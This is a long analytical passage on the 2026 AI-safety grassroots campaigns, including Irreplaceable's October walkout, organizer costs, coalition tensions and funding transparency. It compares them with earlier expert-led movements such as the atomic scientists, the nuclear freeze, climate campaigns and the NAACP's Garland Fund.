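Irreplaceable began with more experienced leaders. According to KQED, climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions launched the group in August 2026. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*, a hostile article, adds that the founders included veterans of 350.org and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group.

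Sunrise was campaigning against AI companies before Irreplaceable launched. On August 10, more than 30 students gathered at OpenAI's new lobbying office in Washington, and some occupied the lobby for two hours. They had just attended a campus organizing training that Sunrise held with two other groups. Common Dreams (2026) reported that police arrested 13 people, by Sunrise's count. The students talked about jobs, drinking water and the industry's spending on elections. Those who were arrested together are likely to know each other well by the time classes start, which would help in planning a campus walkout that fall.

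Irreplaceable says it wants "a say, a stake and a slowdown." The public would decide how and where companies use AI and get a share of the economic benefits, and the slowdown would prevent AI systems that pose existential risks. For its walkout on October 20, the group asked for a freeze on AI development and compared its campaign to the nuclear freeze movement of 1982.

Irreplaceable listed 18 partners for the walkout. At least three, Humans in Control, Stop the AI Race and Evitable, work mainly on AI. Others included National Nurses United, the Women's March, Public Citizen and Food & Water Watch. The AI safety community probably could not have recruited all these partners by itself. But most of them lean left and none is a prominent conservative group, so the walkout did little to win over Republicans.

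No independent national count exists. KQED reported rallies in 50 cities and college campuses but gave a head count for only one, about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Stop the AI Race drew at least 200 people to its march in the city in July, by the lowest estimate. That march was on a Saturday, while the walkout was on a Tuesday, when many people would have had to miss work or a class. San Francisco is also the AI safety community's home base, and Irreplaceable may have put more effort into other places. Still, two dozen people is a poor turnout in the city where the companies are.

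The size of the walkout outside San Francisco is unclear. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) listed seven universities whose students the organizers expected to take part. The station's report on the day, *From classrooms to State House* (2026), said only that "some students" had walked out at colleges such as Northeastern. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* covered three Colorado sites without giving a number for any. If all 50 sites had drawn 24 people each, the total would have been 1,200, but San Francisco may not have been typical.

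A single school did much better a few weeks later, when nearly 200 students walked out of an arts high school in New Haven, Connecticut, according to WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026). The school had used AI to make a poster celebrating a student named Gabriel, who didn't want his image in an AI system. He contacted another student, Ash Emka, and they planned a petition and then a walkout. The school held an assembly that day and told students to discuss the good and bad sides of AI with their neighbors. Emka said she felt belittled, and that nobody told the students that the administrator who came to lead the discussion had a job promoting AI in schools.

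Gabriel and Emka had advantages that a national organizer could not have given them. Everyone at the school knew about the poster, most students probably knew someone who was walking out, and the principal could grant what they wanted. The school was also the kind of small, bounded institution that McAlevey recommends. A student at a large university who wants Congress to freeze AI has none of these advantages, even with a professional organizer's help.

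### Nine organizers for a hundred campuses

Irreplaceable did offer professional help. Protos reports that it was paying organizers $2,000 a week, that its job description gave each of them about a dozen campuses, and that it hoped for walkouts at more than 100 colleges. At that rate, 100 campuses would need

100 ÷ 12 = 8.3,

or nine organizers once the fraction is rounded up, and they would cost

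9 × $2,000 = $18,000 a week.

Nine organizers with a dozen campuses each could cover up to 108 campuses. If all nine had worked the roughly eight weeks between the group's launch and the walkout, their pay would have totaled $144,000. Protos does not say how many organizers Irreplaceable hired or how long they worked, so the actual total could have been quite different. The walkout reached about 50 places, some of them cities, and five organizers could have covered that many campuses.

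Nine organizers seem too few for the job as Protos summarizes it. They also had to contact large numbers of people, form political partnerships and run a program for people who make online videos. Even an organizer who skipped those tasks and worked a 40-hour week would have had only three hours and 20 minutes a week for each campus. She could have held six half-hour conversations in that time, with too little left for travel or a second talk with anyone. In eight weeks she could have spoken to 48 people at a university with perhaps 20,000 students.

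An organizer with this workload has to find one or two capable students on each campus and rely on them for everything else. This can work if the students already have a following, as Gabriel and Emka seem to have had. If they don't, the organizer will probably end up with a small group of students who already agreed with her. Han would call that mobilizing, and it may have been all that anyone could do in eight weeks.

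Humans in Control has proposed a slower approach. Its funding request for a student program estimated that starting a campus chapter would cost about $2,000, which is what Irreplaceable reportedly paid one organizer for a week. The ideal budget for the whole program was $75,000, including $25,000 for up to ten chapters and $25,000 for training and gatherings. At Irreplaceable's reported rate, $75,000 would pay nine organizers for about a month. Ten chapters that last until 2028 would probably be worth more than that month of organizing, but most student groups lose their leaders every spring, and nobody knows yet how many of these chapters would survive.

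### What a richer union lacked

In the best-known contest of this kind, the group with less money for organizers won. In *Resources and Resourcefulness* (2000), the sociologist Marshall Ganz compared two attempts to organize farm workers in California. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, set up the Agricultural Workers Organizing Committee in 1959 and gave it money and professional staff. Three years later, Cesar Chavez, Dolores Huerta and a few others started a rival association with very little money or professional staff. By 1966 Chavez's group had won a contract from a large grape grower, and the two organizations merged under his leadership to become the United Farm Workers.

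The committee's directors were union men who had learned to organize in other industries. They looked for recruits before dawn where contractors hired day laborers, who might be on a different farm the next morning. Chavez had worked in the fields as a boy and then spent a decade organizing Mexican American neighborhoods. He and Huerta built their association through meetings in people's homes. Their circle also included Protestant ministers who knew church people in the cities, and later some young veterans of the civil rights movement.

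This mixture helped when a strike began in the vineyards around Delano in 1965. The growers could replace the strikers, so a strike alone was unlikely to win. Chavez's group asked shoppers in distant cities to boycott the growers' products, and students and churches helped publicize the boycott. The group also marched some 300 miles to the state capital during Lent. Mexican farm workers could recognize the march as a pilgrimage, and other Americans as a civil rights march. Leaders who were all factory organizers, or all farm workers, would have been less likely to think of such a march.

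Ganz concluded that a team finds better strategies when some of its leaders have close ties to the people it wants to organize, others have ties elsewhere, and together they know several ways of campaigning. He also thought it mattered that Chavez's leaders argued about strategy regularly and depended on their members for support. The committee's leaders answered to union officials far away, who could keep paying for a plan that was not working.

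The comparison covers only two organizations, and Ganz was not neutral, since he worked for the United Farm Workers for 16 years. The richer group was also better informed than a short summary suggests. Its Filipino members, led by Larry Itliong, began the Delano strike, and Chavez's association joined them about a week later. Itliong had the close ties that Ganz recommends, but this supports Ganz's explanation, because the committee did best where it had a leader like Itliong.

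By Ganz's standard, the new AI groups have only partly improved their leadership. Warnow knows how to build a national campaign and has many contacts in the climate movement. People in the AI safety community know what the companies are doing and can call someone who works there. These skills and contacts don't give Humans in Control a close tie to a hospital or a rural congregation. The group admits that it still has to build a politically diverse team and has been looking for volunteers among parents and people in small towns. Irreplaceable may be better off because its founders include union leaders, according to KQED, though nurses on a particular ward wouldn't necessarily follow a national union official.

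### The junior partner

AI safety groups that join a larger coalition may find that their partners care more about other issues. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls traditional safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. Its example is a bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released in March 2026. The bill would ban new data centers until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices. It did not define "safe" or include a plan for reaching an international treaty. Sanders spoke at length about extinction risk when he announced it, but Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for deepfakes and electricity bills.

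Anton Leicht, quoted in Transformer, thinks that environmental and labor groups will win any disagreement with safety advocates because they have more supporters and bigger lobbies. Suppose a coalition has 100,000 members, of whom 60,000 joined over data centers, 30,000 over jobs and 10,000 over the risk of extinction. A senator offers strict limits on data centers and help for workers who lose their jobs if the coalition drops its demand for safety tests. The offer would give 90% of the members what they joined for. The safety group could threaten to leave, but it would take only 10,000 members with it.

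The safety group has more bargaining power before it joins a coalition, while the other groups still need its money or experts. It could use that time to ask its partners to agree not to trade away certain demands. The groups behind the London march did something like this when they settled their demand before the assembly met. A partner may still break such an agreement under pressure, but it would have to do so openly.

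McCoy thinks staying out would be worse. He told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that organize will decide what the law contains. The AI safety community can't match the industry's money on its own. He argues that concerns about jobs, children and surveillance will bring people to a protest. He calls these issues symptoms of a disease that also worries the safety community: a few unaccountable billionaires with too much power.

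Protests by parents already give some support to the first part of this argument. In November, parents and their children protested outside Google's New York headquarters against AI in schools, and an alliance of parents' groups held rallies in six other cities the same day. Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026) reports that New York had by then enacted a one-year moratorium on generative AI for many elementary and middle school students. Google had also announced that it would turn off its AI tools for schools unless administrators asked for them. The article does not show that parents' pressure caused either decision. But officials and a company were already making rules about AI in classrooms, and parents, rather than AI safety researchers, were pressing them.

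The disease metaphor is less convincing, because a coalition could cure McCoy's disease completely and still leave safety researchers with their original worry, which is how to control a superintelligent system. A government could make the owners of AI companies less powerful by taxing the companies heavily, breaking them up or taking them over. None of these measures would provide a way to control such a system, and a public laboratory could lose control of one too.

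The events of October 20 partly support both Leicht and McCoy. Irreplaceable's page for the walkout opened with statements from AI researchers and executives, several of them about AI killing everyone, but people at the local rallies mostly talked about other things. In Denver, an organizer demanded limits on data centers. In Boston, the president of the state teachers' union asked for "educators, not ed-tech". Students at Florida A&M University marched with Dream Defenders, a civil rights group. WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* reported that their main concerns were surveillance and employers who use AI to reject job applicants.

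Local television reports are short, and some of these people may also have worried about extinction. But if they spoke to their members of Congress as they did to reporters, those members would have heard a lot about data centers and very little about superintelligence. Irreplaceable could give each campus a short statement of the freeze demand to read aloud with its own complaints.

An example from Congress supports McCoy's view. On September 3, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Sanders had therefore moved closer to the AI safety community's position during the months when he was leading the populist campaign against the industry. But he had also met Yudkowsky and other researchers in February, so the populists were not solely responsible for the shift. He is also only one senator, and Transformer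 doubts that Ocasio-Cortez, his likely successor as leader of the populist left, shares his concern.

### Who directs the new groups?

Critics call the new groups astroturf, meaning campaigns that present themselves as grassroots while their funders or founders direct them. The charge is part of a broader attack on effective altruism (EA). AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, sees EA organizations as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, answered that people sometimes misunderstand the movement's ideas and that it could explain them better. His answer is reasonable but incomplete, because it does not tell a student at a walkout who is paying the organizer.

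Protos bases its case against Irreplaceable on the group's paid organizers, its undisclosed donors and the career of Jeremy Ornstein. KQED confirms that Ornstein led the San Francisco rally for Irreplaceable. Protos reports that The Atlantic said he was also working for the Center for AI Safety, and that the founder of an AI safety fellowship said Irreplaceable came out of the Center. Both claims are secondhand, and Protos is unsympathetic to the group. The claims are also compatible with KQED's account of the founders, since the Center could have helped start Irreplaceable and then left climate and labor organizers to run it.

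Paying organizers proves very little, because unions and environmental groups do it too. Secrecy about donors is a bigger problem. Irreplaceable calls itself "people-powered" and asks for donations on its home page, but does not name its donors there. Transformer reported in the spring that some child safety groups quit a coalition on AI and children after they discovered that OpenAI was funding it. A nurses' union working with Irreplaceable might also quit if it learned from a hostile article that the group had started at an AI safety nonprofit. It would be less likely to leave if Irreplaceable had told it at the beginning.

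Humans in Control has been more open. Under its published gift policy, it takes money from employees of the leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives. This makes it harder for a chief executive to buy influence, but it does little to make the group independent of the industry's wealth, since an early employee with valuable shares could give more than thousands of ordinary members combined.

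Disclosure would not settle who makes the decisions. Suppose the volunteers in one state vote to stop talking about superintelligence and campaign only against data centers. If the national office lets them, safety becomes a secondary goal in an organization created to promote it. If the office overrules them, critics can say that the members have no real power. Humans in Control says it uses training, agreements and clear core messages to deal with volunteers who favor policies that would not reduce the risks it cares about. In practice, this means volunteers cannot vote to change the founders' goal.

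That isn't dishonest if volunteers know it when they join. People who join an antiwar group do not expect to vote on whether it should support the war. But members need to control something, as the volunteers in Han's active chapters did. A local team could choose its own leader, which candidate to press and which local complaint to start with. A national office that made those choices too would deserve the critics' label, whoever funded it.

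Humans First is the most open to criticism. It changed from a bipartisan group to a conservative one within about a month of The Dossier's first article, and The Dossier found no sign that any members had objected. Kremer said that the Big Tech billionaires who had silenced conservatives now wanted unlimited power to build dangerous AI. The Dossier replied that a Big Tech billionaire's money backed her own group. She could answer this by publishing a list of donors, and if Moskovitz is not on it, The Dossier would have to withdraw its main accusation.

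### Paying for grassroots work

Gates returned to the subject in November 2026, after leaving full-time grassroots work. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), compiled with an anonymous co-author, surveys grassroots groups. Most of the groups wrote their own summaries and nobody checked their claims, so the survey is more useful as a directory than as evidence of what they have achieved. Gates thought that donors had given grassroots groups far too little compared with the rest of AI safety, and that the shortage had made some of them timid. Given how urgent and promising grassroots work was, Gates thought it might be the most underfunded area of AI safety.

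A founder of one of these groups is bound to be sympathetic, but the available figures support the same conclusion. According to the Dossier, Coefficient Giving has granted the Center for AI Safety 20 times what PauseAI says it has run on since 2023, though the grants may cover more years. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore projected a one-year budget of $440,000 for PauseAI US. At the rate Irreplaceable reportedly paid, that would hire four organizers for a year and leave little for other expenses. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports the AI industry, was on course to spend $200 million on the 2026 elections, according to Common Dreams.

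Small budgets don't prove that more money would be well spent. Political funds mostly buy advertising, and a grassroots group can't use a sudden grant to develop trusted local leaders as quickly as a campaign can buy airtime. Donors may also have had good reasons to prefer research. Gates's survey can't settle this because it doesn't compare what groups achieved with what they spent. A donor could learn more by giving equal grants to several groups and asking each, six months later, how many of its volunteers were leading teams.

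The shortage may not last. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects employees of AI companies to become very rich when the companies go public, and many of them want to spend money on AI policy. He warns that if the money visibly goes to a handful of organizations, it will arouse suspicion and provoke opponents. Washington has only a few AI safety advocacy groups that could use it, and they have an incentive to protect their position. Leicht wants donors to support a much wider range of groups, including new ones.

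His warning applies even more to grassroots groups, which depend on looking independent. If an Anthropic employee paid for most of Humans in Control, The Dossier could criticize its funding with little exaggeration. Members' dues would be a better defense, though they would bring in much less. Chavez's association charged dues even to very poor farm workers, so its leaders had to keep those workers satisfied. Humans in Control asks for small recurring donations partly to broaden its donor base.

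Gates also wrote that new money would be most useful within weeks, because the time left to slow AI down is probably short. Humans in Control, however, expects to need years to build its organization. A donor who wants results within weeks will usually get a rally or a petition, because a group can produce those quickly. Developing local leaders would require paying an organizer for much longer. At $2,000 a week, one organizer costs $104,000 a year, and she could spend that year on two or three campuses instead of a dozen.

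## What happened when experts helped start earlier mass movements?

The new AI groups are too young to show how well experts and organizers work together over several years, but earlier movements have longer records. Physicists lobbied Congress over the atomic bomb in 1945 and 1946, and a defense analyst wrote the proposal behind the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. Climate scientists issued warnings for decades before large crowds marched over climate change. Civil rights lawyers fought school segregation with money from a radical foundation, and scholars still argue over whether that money changed the goals of the lawyers' organization.

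### The atomic scientists borrow a public

Most of the scientists who built the atomic bomb had no political experience when they began lobbying. The historian Alice Kimball Smith told their story in *A Peril and a Hope* (1965). She had lived at Los Alamos during the war and knew many of the people she wrote about, so her account is well informed but sympathetic.

In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, the War Department asked Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill. It would have let military officers help run atomic energy and allowed prison sentences for scientists who broke its secrecy rules. The House committee at first held only one day of hearings. Scientists in Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos had already formed local associations, which sent members to Washington to stop the bill. The associations soon joined to form what became the Federation of American Scientists, with roughly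 3,000 members.

Hardly anyone in Congress understood nuclear physics, so senators and reporters were eager to hear from people who did. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a new committee on atomic energy, took on the physicist Edward Condon as his adviser. That December McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge.

The scientists worked through a committee of several dozen national organizations, including unions, churches and women's groups, which passed the scientists' pamphlets on to their members. They never recruited a mass membership themselves. When Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed giving a military board a say in the civilian commission's decisions, thousands of people wrote to Congress to object, and he accepted a weaker version. The campaign took ten months, ending when President Truman signed McMahon's bill in August 1946. McAlevey would probably call it advocacy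 with some mobilizing at the end.

The scientists failed to win international control of the bomb, the issue many of them cared about most. The United States presented a plan to the United Nations in June 1946, the Soviet Union rejected it, and an arms race followed. Letters from American churchgoers could put pressure on senators but had no influence on Stalin.

Like the physicists, AI safety researchers want both domestic rules and an international agreement, but the physicists' record is encouraging only for domestic rules. The physicists had another advantage because no industry yet made its money from atomic energy. AI companies employ many of the leading experts on AI and can send them to the same hearings as safety researchers.

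Experts can repeat a warning for decades, but they need other people to turn it into a campaign. In 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by veterans of the bomb project, introduced the Doomsday Clock to show how close the world was to nuclear war. David Meyer, a sociologist who wrote his first book about the nuclear freeze, recalls in *Froze and reversed the arms race* (Politics Outdoors, 2026) that changes to the clock used to be big news. In 2026 it stood at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever, and he thinks the public barely notices.

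### The freeze starts with a simple demand

Randall Forsberg started as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm, learned to analyze military forces, and went on to doctoral study at MIT. In 1979 she took her idea for a nuclear freeze to the annual meeting of Mobilization for Survival, a coalition of peace and antinuclear groups. According to Common Dreams' *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign Prevented an Apocalypse, So Can the Climate Movement* (2015), she then set out the idea in four pages, under the title "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She and other activists also drew up a four-year plan, which started with broad education and organizing and left Washington for later.

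The call asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. In *Freeze AI!*, an essay on what AI campaigners can learn from the freeze, Lovely (2026) stresses how simple this demand was. Forsberg believed that most people avoided campaigns against a single weapon because these involved technical arguments and asked one side to disarm alone. She could make the technical arguments herself, but she used her expertise to write a demand that ordinary supporters could defend without them.

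Irreplaceable's demand for an AI freeze is about as simple as the demand for a nuclear freeze, and Stop the AI Race also asks rivals to stop together. Checking compliance would be harder with AI. Satellites could count missile silos in the 1980s. Today they can photograph a data center, but they can't show whether the computers inside are training a new model.

Experienced peace activists then took over much of the work. In 1980 Randy Kehler, who had resisted the draft during the Vietnam War, and other local activists put the freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. Lovely reports that 59% of voters approved it, in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. A ballot question is useful to organizers because it gives volunteers a deadline for talking to their neighbors, and organizers can see from the results which towns need more work.

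Other states and cities held their own votes. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) claims that a third of the American electorate took part by 1982. Lovely says only that the votes covered about a third of the electorate, which is more plausible because fewer than half of eligible Americans vote in a typical midterm election. On June 12, 1982, around a million people marched in New York, and organizers delivered petitions with 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations. Polls in 1982 and 1983 found that more than 70% of the public supported a freeze.

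According to a history by Henry Maar that Lovely cites, religious groups were the campaign's most important backers, and the Catholic bishops were its "moral backbone". Unions, retired admirals and people who wanted a balanced budget also joined. Many freeze groups met in churches, where organizers could reach people who had come to worship rather than to protest. Even a better proposal from Forsberg could not have drawn a million marchers without congregations and peace groups that already had members, meeting rooms and people who knew how to run a petition drive.

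Reagan also helped, unintentionally. One of his defense officials said that the country could recover from an all-out nuclear war in two to four years, and that everyone would survive if there were "enough shovels to go around". The Arms Control Association's *Freeze! The Grassroots Movement to Halt the Arms Race* describes how the administration told cities to plan for mass evacuation. Meyer argues that movements against nuclear weapons come and go, and peak when world events alarm people and determined organizers are ready to use that alarm. PauseAI's record week after Jacob Coxon's resignation fits this pattern, though on a far smaller scale.

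### Did the freeze win?

Neither country froze its arsenal in response to the campaign. Politicians took up the proposal quickly. Truthout's *Reviving the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* says some were "a bit too eager" and brought it to Congress before the campaign had finished mobilizing the public. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982, about halfway through the four-year plan. The House passed a nonbinding version in May 1983 and voted later that month to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile.

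A representative could therefore tell freeze supporters that he had voted with them and still fund the weapon they opposed. AI campaigners could have the same trouble with the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill because it left "safe" undefined. A vague demand is easy for supporters to endorse, but it is also easy for a politician who plans to do very little to endorse.

There is a better case that the campaign changed Reagan's behavior. Politics Outdoors credits it with helping the Democrats make large gains in the 1982 elections and says that Reagan ran for reelection as a convert to arms control. He later negotiated real reductions with Mikhail Gorbachev. Meyer grants that Gorbachev made those agreements possible, and Reagan himself had long disliked nuclear weapons. A participant in the 1982 rally, writing in The Nation, calls the rally one of many causes of the 1987 treaty that abolished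 a whole class of missiles. She puts more weight on the months of organizing beforehand, which trained people for later work.

These judgments come from a scholar who admires the movement and a woman who helped build it. Gorbachev might have offered Reagan the same terms without the protests. But Reagan also had to accept them, and by then he had spent an election campaign telling voters that nobody could win a nuclear war.

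### Climate scientists wait for a movement

In June 1988 James Hansen, a NASA scientist, told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. Governments set up an international scientific panel on the subject that year. Over the next two decades scientists produced increasingly strong evidence, but emissions kept rising. Waging Nonviolence points out that Greta Thunberg's 2018 school strike spread so fast only after many years of grassroots work and increasingly desperate warnings from scientists.

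The writer Bill McKibben founded 350.org with a few Middlebury College students, including Jon Warnow. They named it after climate scientist James Hansen's estimate that carbon dioxide should make up no more than 350 parts per million of the atmosphere. The students asked people around the world to hold local events about the number. Ten years later, the Sunrise Movement also organized around scientists' findings. In November 2018, a month after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported how little time was left to limit warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius, Sunrise members occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, who led the House Democrats.

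Both groups built their demands around published findings, without hiring the scientists or answering to them. The scientists could therefore continue their research, but organizers were also free to simplify the findings. "Twelve years to save the planet" was a popular summary of the 2018 report, and many climate scientists disliked it because the damage grows gradually and nothing special happens in the twelfth year.

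### Skocpol on the bill that died in the Senate

Between the foundings of 350.org and Sunrise, American environmental groups tried to pass a climate law mostly by negotiation. The bill would have set up a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to pollute. The big environmental groups worked on it with large companies through the United States Climate Action Partnership. The House passed a version in 2009, but it died in the Senate in 2010.

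The Rockefeller Family Fund commissioned the political scientist Theda Skocpol to find out why. Her *Naming the Problem* (2013) compares the effort with the campaign for health reform, which barely succeeded in the same Congress. According to Harvard Magazine's summary of her account, *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013), the partnership relied on deals in Congress and did little to energize supporters. It expected its business members to bring in Republican votes, which it needed because Democrats from states rich in fossil fuels usually vote against carbon limits.

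Skocpol blamed the failure of cap and trade on a division of labor in which insiders wrote the bill while others used polls and advertising to build vague public approval. Senators who wavered on the bill heard mostly from lobbyists. The health reformers had a coalition of unions and community groups that organized in many states and pushed for somewhat more than Congress was likely to pass, so a wavering senator could expect to hear from people at home.

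The bill was also hard to organize around. Skocpol preferred a proposal from Senators Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins that would have auctioned the permits and returned most of the money to the public. Suppose that under this plan a family paid $300 more a year for energy and received a check for $400. An organizer could tell them they would be $100 better off. She would struggle to explain what the family gained from permits that Congress gave to its electric company.

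Several critics thought Skocpol had blamed the wrong thing. Legal Planet's *The Future of Climate Politics* (2013) lists one reply whose title begins "The problem wasn't the green groups". Carbon Tax Center's *Cap-and-Trade Post-Mortems Overlook Fatal Flaw of Hide the Price* (2013) argues that the fatal mistake was hiding from voters that the policy would raise the price of carbon. *The Challenges of Climate Change Policy* attributes the failure to a combination of louder disputes over the causes of warming, poor policy choices and unlucky events. Skocpol had considered two other common explanations, the recession and weak leadership from President Obama, and thought them too easy.

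McKibben's deeper objection, in Grist's *Beyond baby steps*, was that designing a bill that can pass is "at best half the battle", because the climate responds to emissions and not to political success. A partial health reform still helps some sick people, but a small carbon price might come too late to do much good. AI safety campaigners who want a treaty on superintelligence could make the same objection to a disclosure rule.

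Skocpol's comparison is useful but weak, because it covers only two bills and they differed in more than organizing. Health reform passed the Senate without any Republican votes, but cap and trade needed some because coal-state Democrats opposed it. Union members in Chicago or New York could not have pressured those Republicans. A second report, by the journalists Petra Bartosiewicz and Marissa Miley, reached similar conclusions, but it isn't independent evidence, because Skocpol relied heavily on their interviews.

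The Dish's *What Happened To Cap-And-Trade?* (2013) quotes Skocpol's observation that each player blamed the others and decided that its own favorite approach would have worked. A critic could say the same of Skocpol, who had spent years writing about the decline of membership organizations. She may still be right that the partnership had too few supporters to call on when its Republican votes failed to appear.

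In 2022 the Senate passed a much larger climate law by one vote. Years of marches and sit-ins had made climate a priority for Democrats, but two senators worked out the final text in private. No Republican voted for it, and a Republican Congress cut back many of its subsidies in 2025. Transformer reports that AI safety activists disagree about whether to copy the climate movement. Both sides can cite the 2022 law, since it took both public pressure and a private deal, and neither prevented the 2025 cuts.

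### Who set the NAACP's agenda?

The NAACP, the leading civil rights organization of its time, spent its early years fighting lynching. It organized mass demonstrations and got an anti-lynching bill through the House in 1922, though the bill died in the Senate. The next year it won *Moore v. Dempsey*, in which the Supreme Court held that a trial under the influence of a mob was not fair. By the 1930s it had turned toward lawsuits over schools. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), Megan Ming Francis argued that a white funder caused the change.

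The funder was the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund. Charles Garland, a young radical, had refused an inheritance of about a million dollars. Roger Baldwin, the founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to accept it and give it away through a board of activists. Garland told the board not to use grants to control anyone's policy. But in May 1929 the board stopped taking applications and decided to choose its own projects.

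Francis read the minutes of NAACP board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often they mentioned racial violence, labor, education and voting. Racial violence was mentioned most often in every year through 1931, and mentions of education then rose sharply.

She also followed the grant through several drafts. A 1929 proposal was for roughly $300,000, of which only $10,000 was for anti-lynching work. The Fund's board wanted something cheaper, and the 1930 version was for $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, railroad cars, juries and housing, with nothing for anti-lynching work. Walter White, the NAACP's acting head, was slow to send the figures that Morris Ernst, a lawyer on the Fund's board, kept requesting. When White sent a draft along the lines Ernst had suggested, he added that he had "no pride of authorship". The board approved the plan six to five.

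Francis calls this movement capture, in which a funder uses its money to change what an organization works on, without needing to give it orders. She expects it to happen most easily when an organization is young or short of money and has few other donors. The NAACP had received no large gifts before the Garland Fund's, because rich donors thought it too radical.

The historian John Fabian Witt disagrees. Dan Ernst (2020), in *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund*, summarizes Witt's debate with Francis as being over "who captured whom". Witt thinks the NAACP's leaders also steered the Fund's money toward plans they already had. One of those leaders, James Weldon Johnson, sat on the Fund's board and the committee that drafted the grant. W. E. B. Du Bois, who edited the NAACP's magazine, had asked the Fund in 1924 for money to study unequal schools in the South.

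Witt (2022) adds in *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* that the Fund's directors were unlikely people to push anyone into court. Many of them distrusted judges, who had spent decades ruling against unions. Most of the Fund's money went to the labor movement and the radical press, and only about 3% went to the NAACP's lawsuits. The directors began funding the lawsuits after years of paying for strikes that failed.

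Francis had anticipated part of this. She accepts that the NAACP had to stay solvent, but she objects that historians who call its choice strategic take white funders at their word and overlook how little room black leaders had to refuse. A memo Johnson wrote for the Fund in 1924 supports her on the order of priorities, since he put the campaign against lynching first among his five recommendations and school funding last.

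The memo also shows that education was on Johnson's list before the Fund began designing its own projects. So the money probably moved an existing aim from the bottom of the list to the top, a smaller change than Francis's strongest statements imply. But people who feared lynching more than bad schools had reason to mind it. Risa Goluboff, another legal historian, had once used the lawsuit plan as evidence that the NAACP cared little about black workers. After Witt published a book on the Fund, Goluboff (2025) wrote in *Putting labor, civil rights, and civil liberties at the center* that her earlier treatment of the Fund was "fleeting and piecemeal".

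The amount of money makes the dispute harder to settle. After the stock market crash, the Fund paid barely $30,000 of the $100,000. If the NAACP had taken up school cases only to get the grant, it could have dropped them when the grant shrank, but its lawyers continued for another 20 years. However, it had hired those lawyers to fight school cases, so they naturally kept doing so. Charles Hamilton Houston, who ran the campaign from 1934, narrowed it to education because he could not afford to fight over railroads as well.

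### Lawsuits before organizing

One reason the Fund's committee went to court was that its members thought black workers in the South could not yet organize safely. Balkinization's *The Radical Fund Behind Brown* (2025) quotes a statement by Johnson and White that black people did "not dare organize" and that "mere money" would do little about it. They hoped legal victories would make people bolder. Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)*, therefore treats the lawsuits as part of a labor strategy rather than an alternative to one.

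The campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, in which the Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools. A year later, black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, began a boycott of the city's segregated buses. E. D. Nixon, who helped start it, led the local branch of the Brotherhood of Sleeping Car Porters, a union that the Garland Fund had once supported. The boycott lasted more than a year and ended after federal courts, relying on *Brown*, struck down segregation on the buses. Ending it took both residents willing to walk to work for a year and lawyers who could win a ruling that the city had to obey.

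The victory in *Brown* also harmed many black teachers. Witt cites estimates that nearly 40,000 of them lost their positions over the next 25 years as school districts integrated. Black teachers had been vital members of local NAACP chapters, and some had supported suing for equal pay and equal funding instead. Nathan Margold, the lawyer who designed the campaign, thought this would take thousands of separate lawsuits. He may well have been right, but the teachers had far more to lose from his plan than he did.

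A funder can also redirect a movement without changing anyone's mind, by choosing which of its organizations to fund. The Rockefeller Archive Center applies Francis's idea to the Ford Foundation, whose largest civil rights grants in the late 1960s went to the NAACP and the National Urban League, strengthening the movement's moderate groups. One Ford officer preferred "rational" and "constructive" programs to "the man in the street".

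Francis's conditions apply to most of the new AI groups, which are young and depend on few donors. These groups could also apply her method by publishing their board meeting agendas for the year before and the year after a large grant. If data centers or jobs disappeared from the agendas after a donor who cared only about extinction began funding the group, members could ask why.

### What four famous cases can show

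| | Atomic scientists | Nuclear freeze | Climate | NAACP and Garland Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What experts supplied | Knowledge of the bomb | A simple proposal | Warnings, targets and policy designs | Legal strategy |
| Who organized | Unions, churches and women's groups | Peace activists and churches | Students and activists, but few people for cap and trade | NAACP branches, and later local boycott leaders |
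| How they worked together | Through a committee that distributed pamphlets | Forsberg planned the campaign with activists | Organizers used published research | Through grants and lawsuits |
| What they won | Civilian control, but no international agreement | Pressure on Reagan, but no freeze | A 2022 law that Congress later cut back | *Brown*, with heavy losses for black teachers |

The cases took very different amounts of time. The scientists got their law in ten months and the freeze had its great rally within about three years of Forsberg's speech, but *Brown* came 24 years after the grant and the climate law 34 years after Hansen's testimony. In the two fast cases, which will naturally appeal to campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years, the experts used churches, unions or peace groups that other people had spent decades building.

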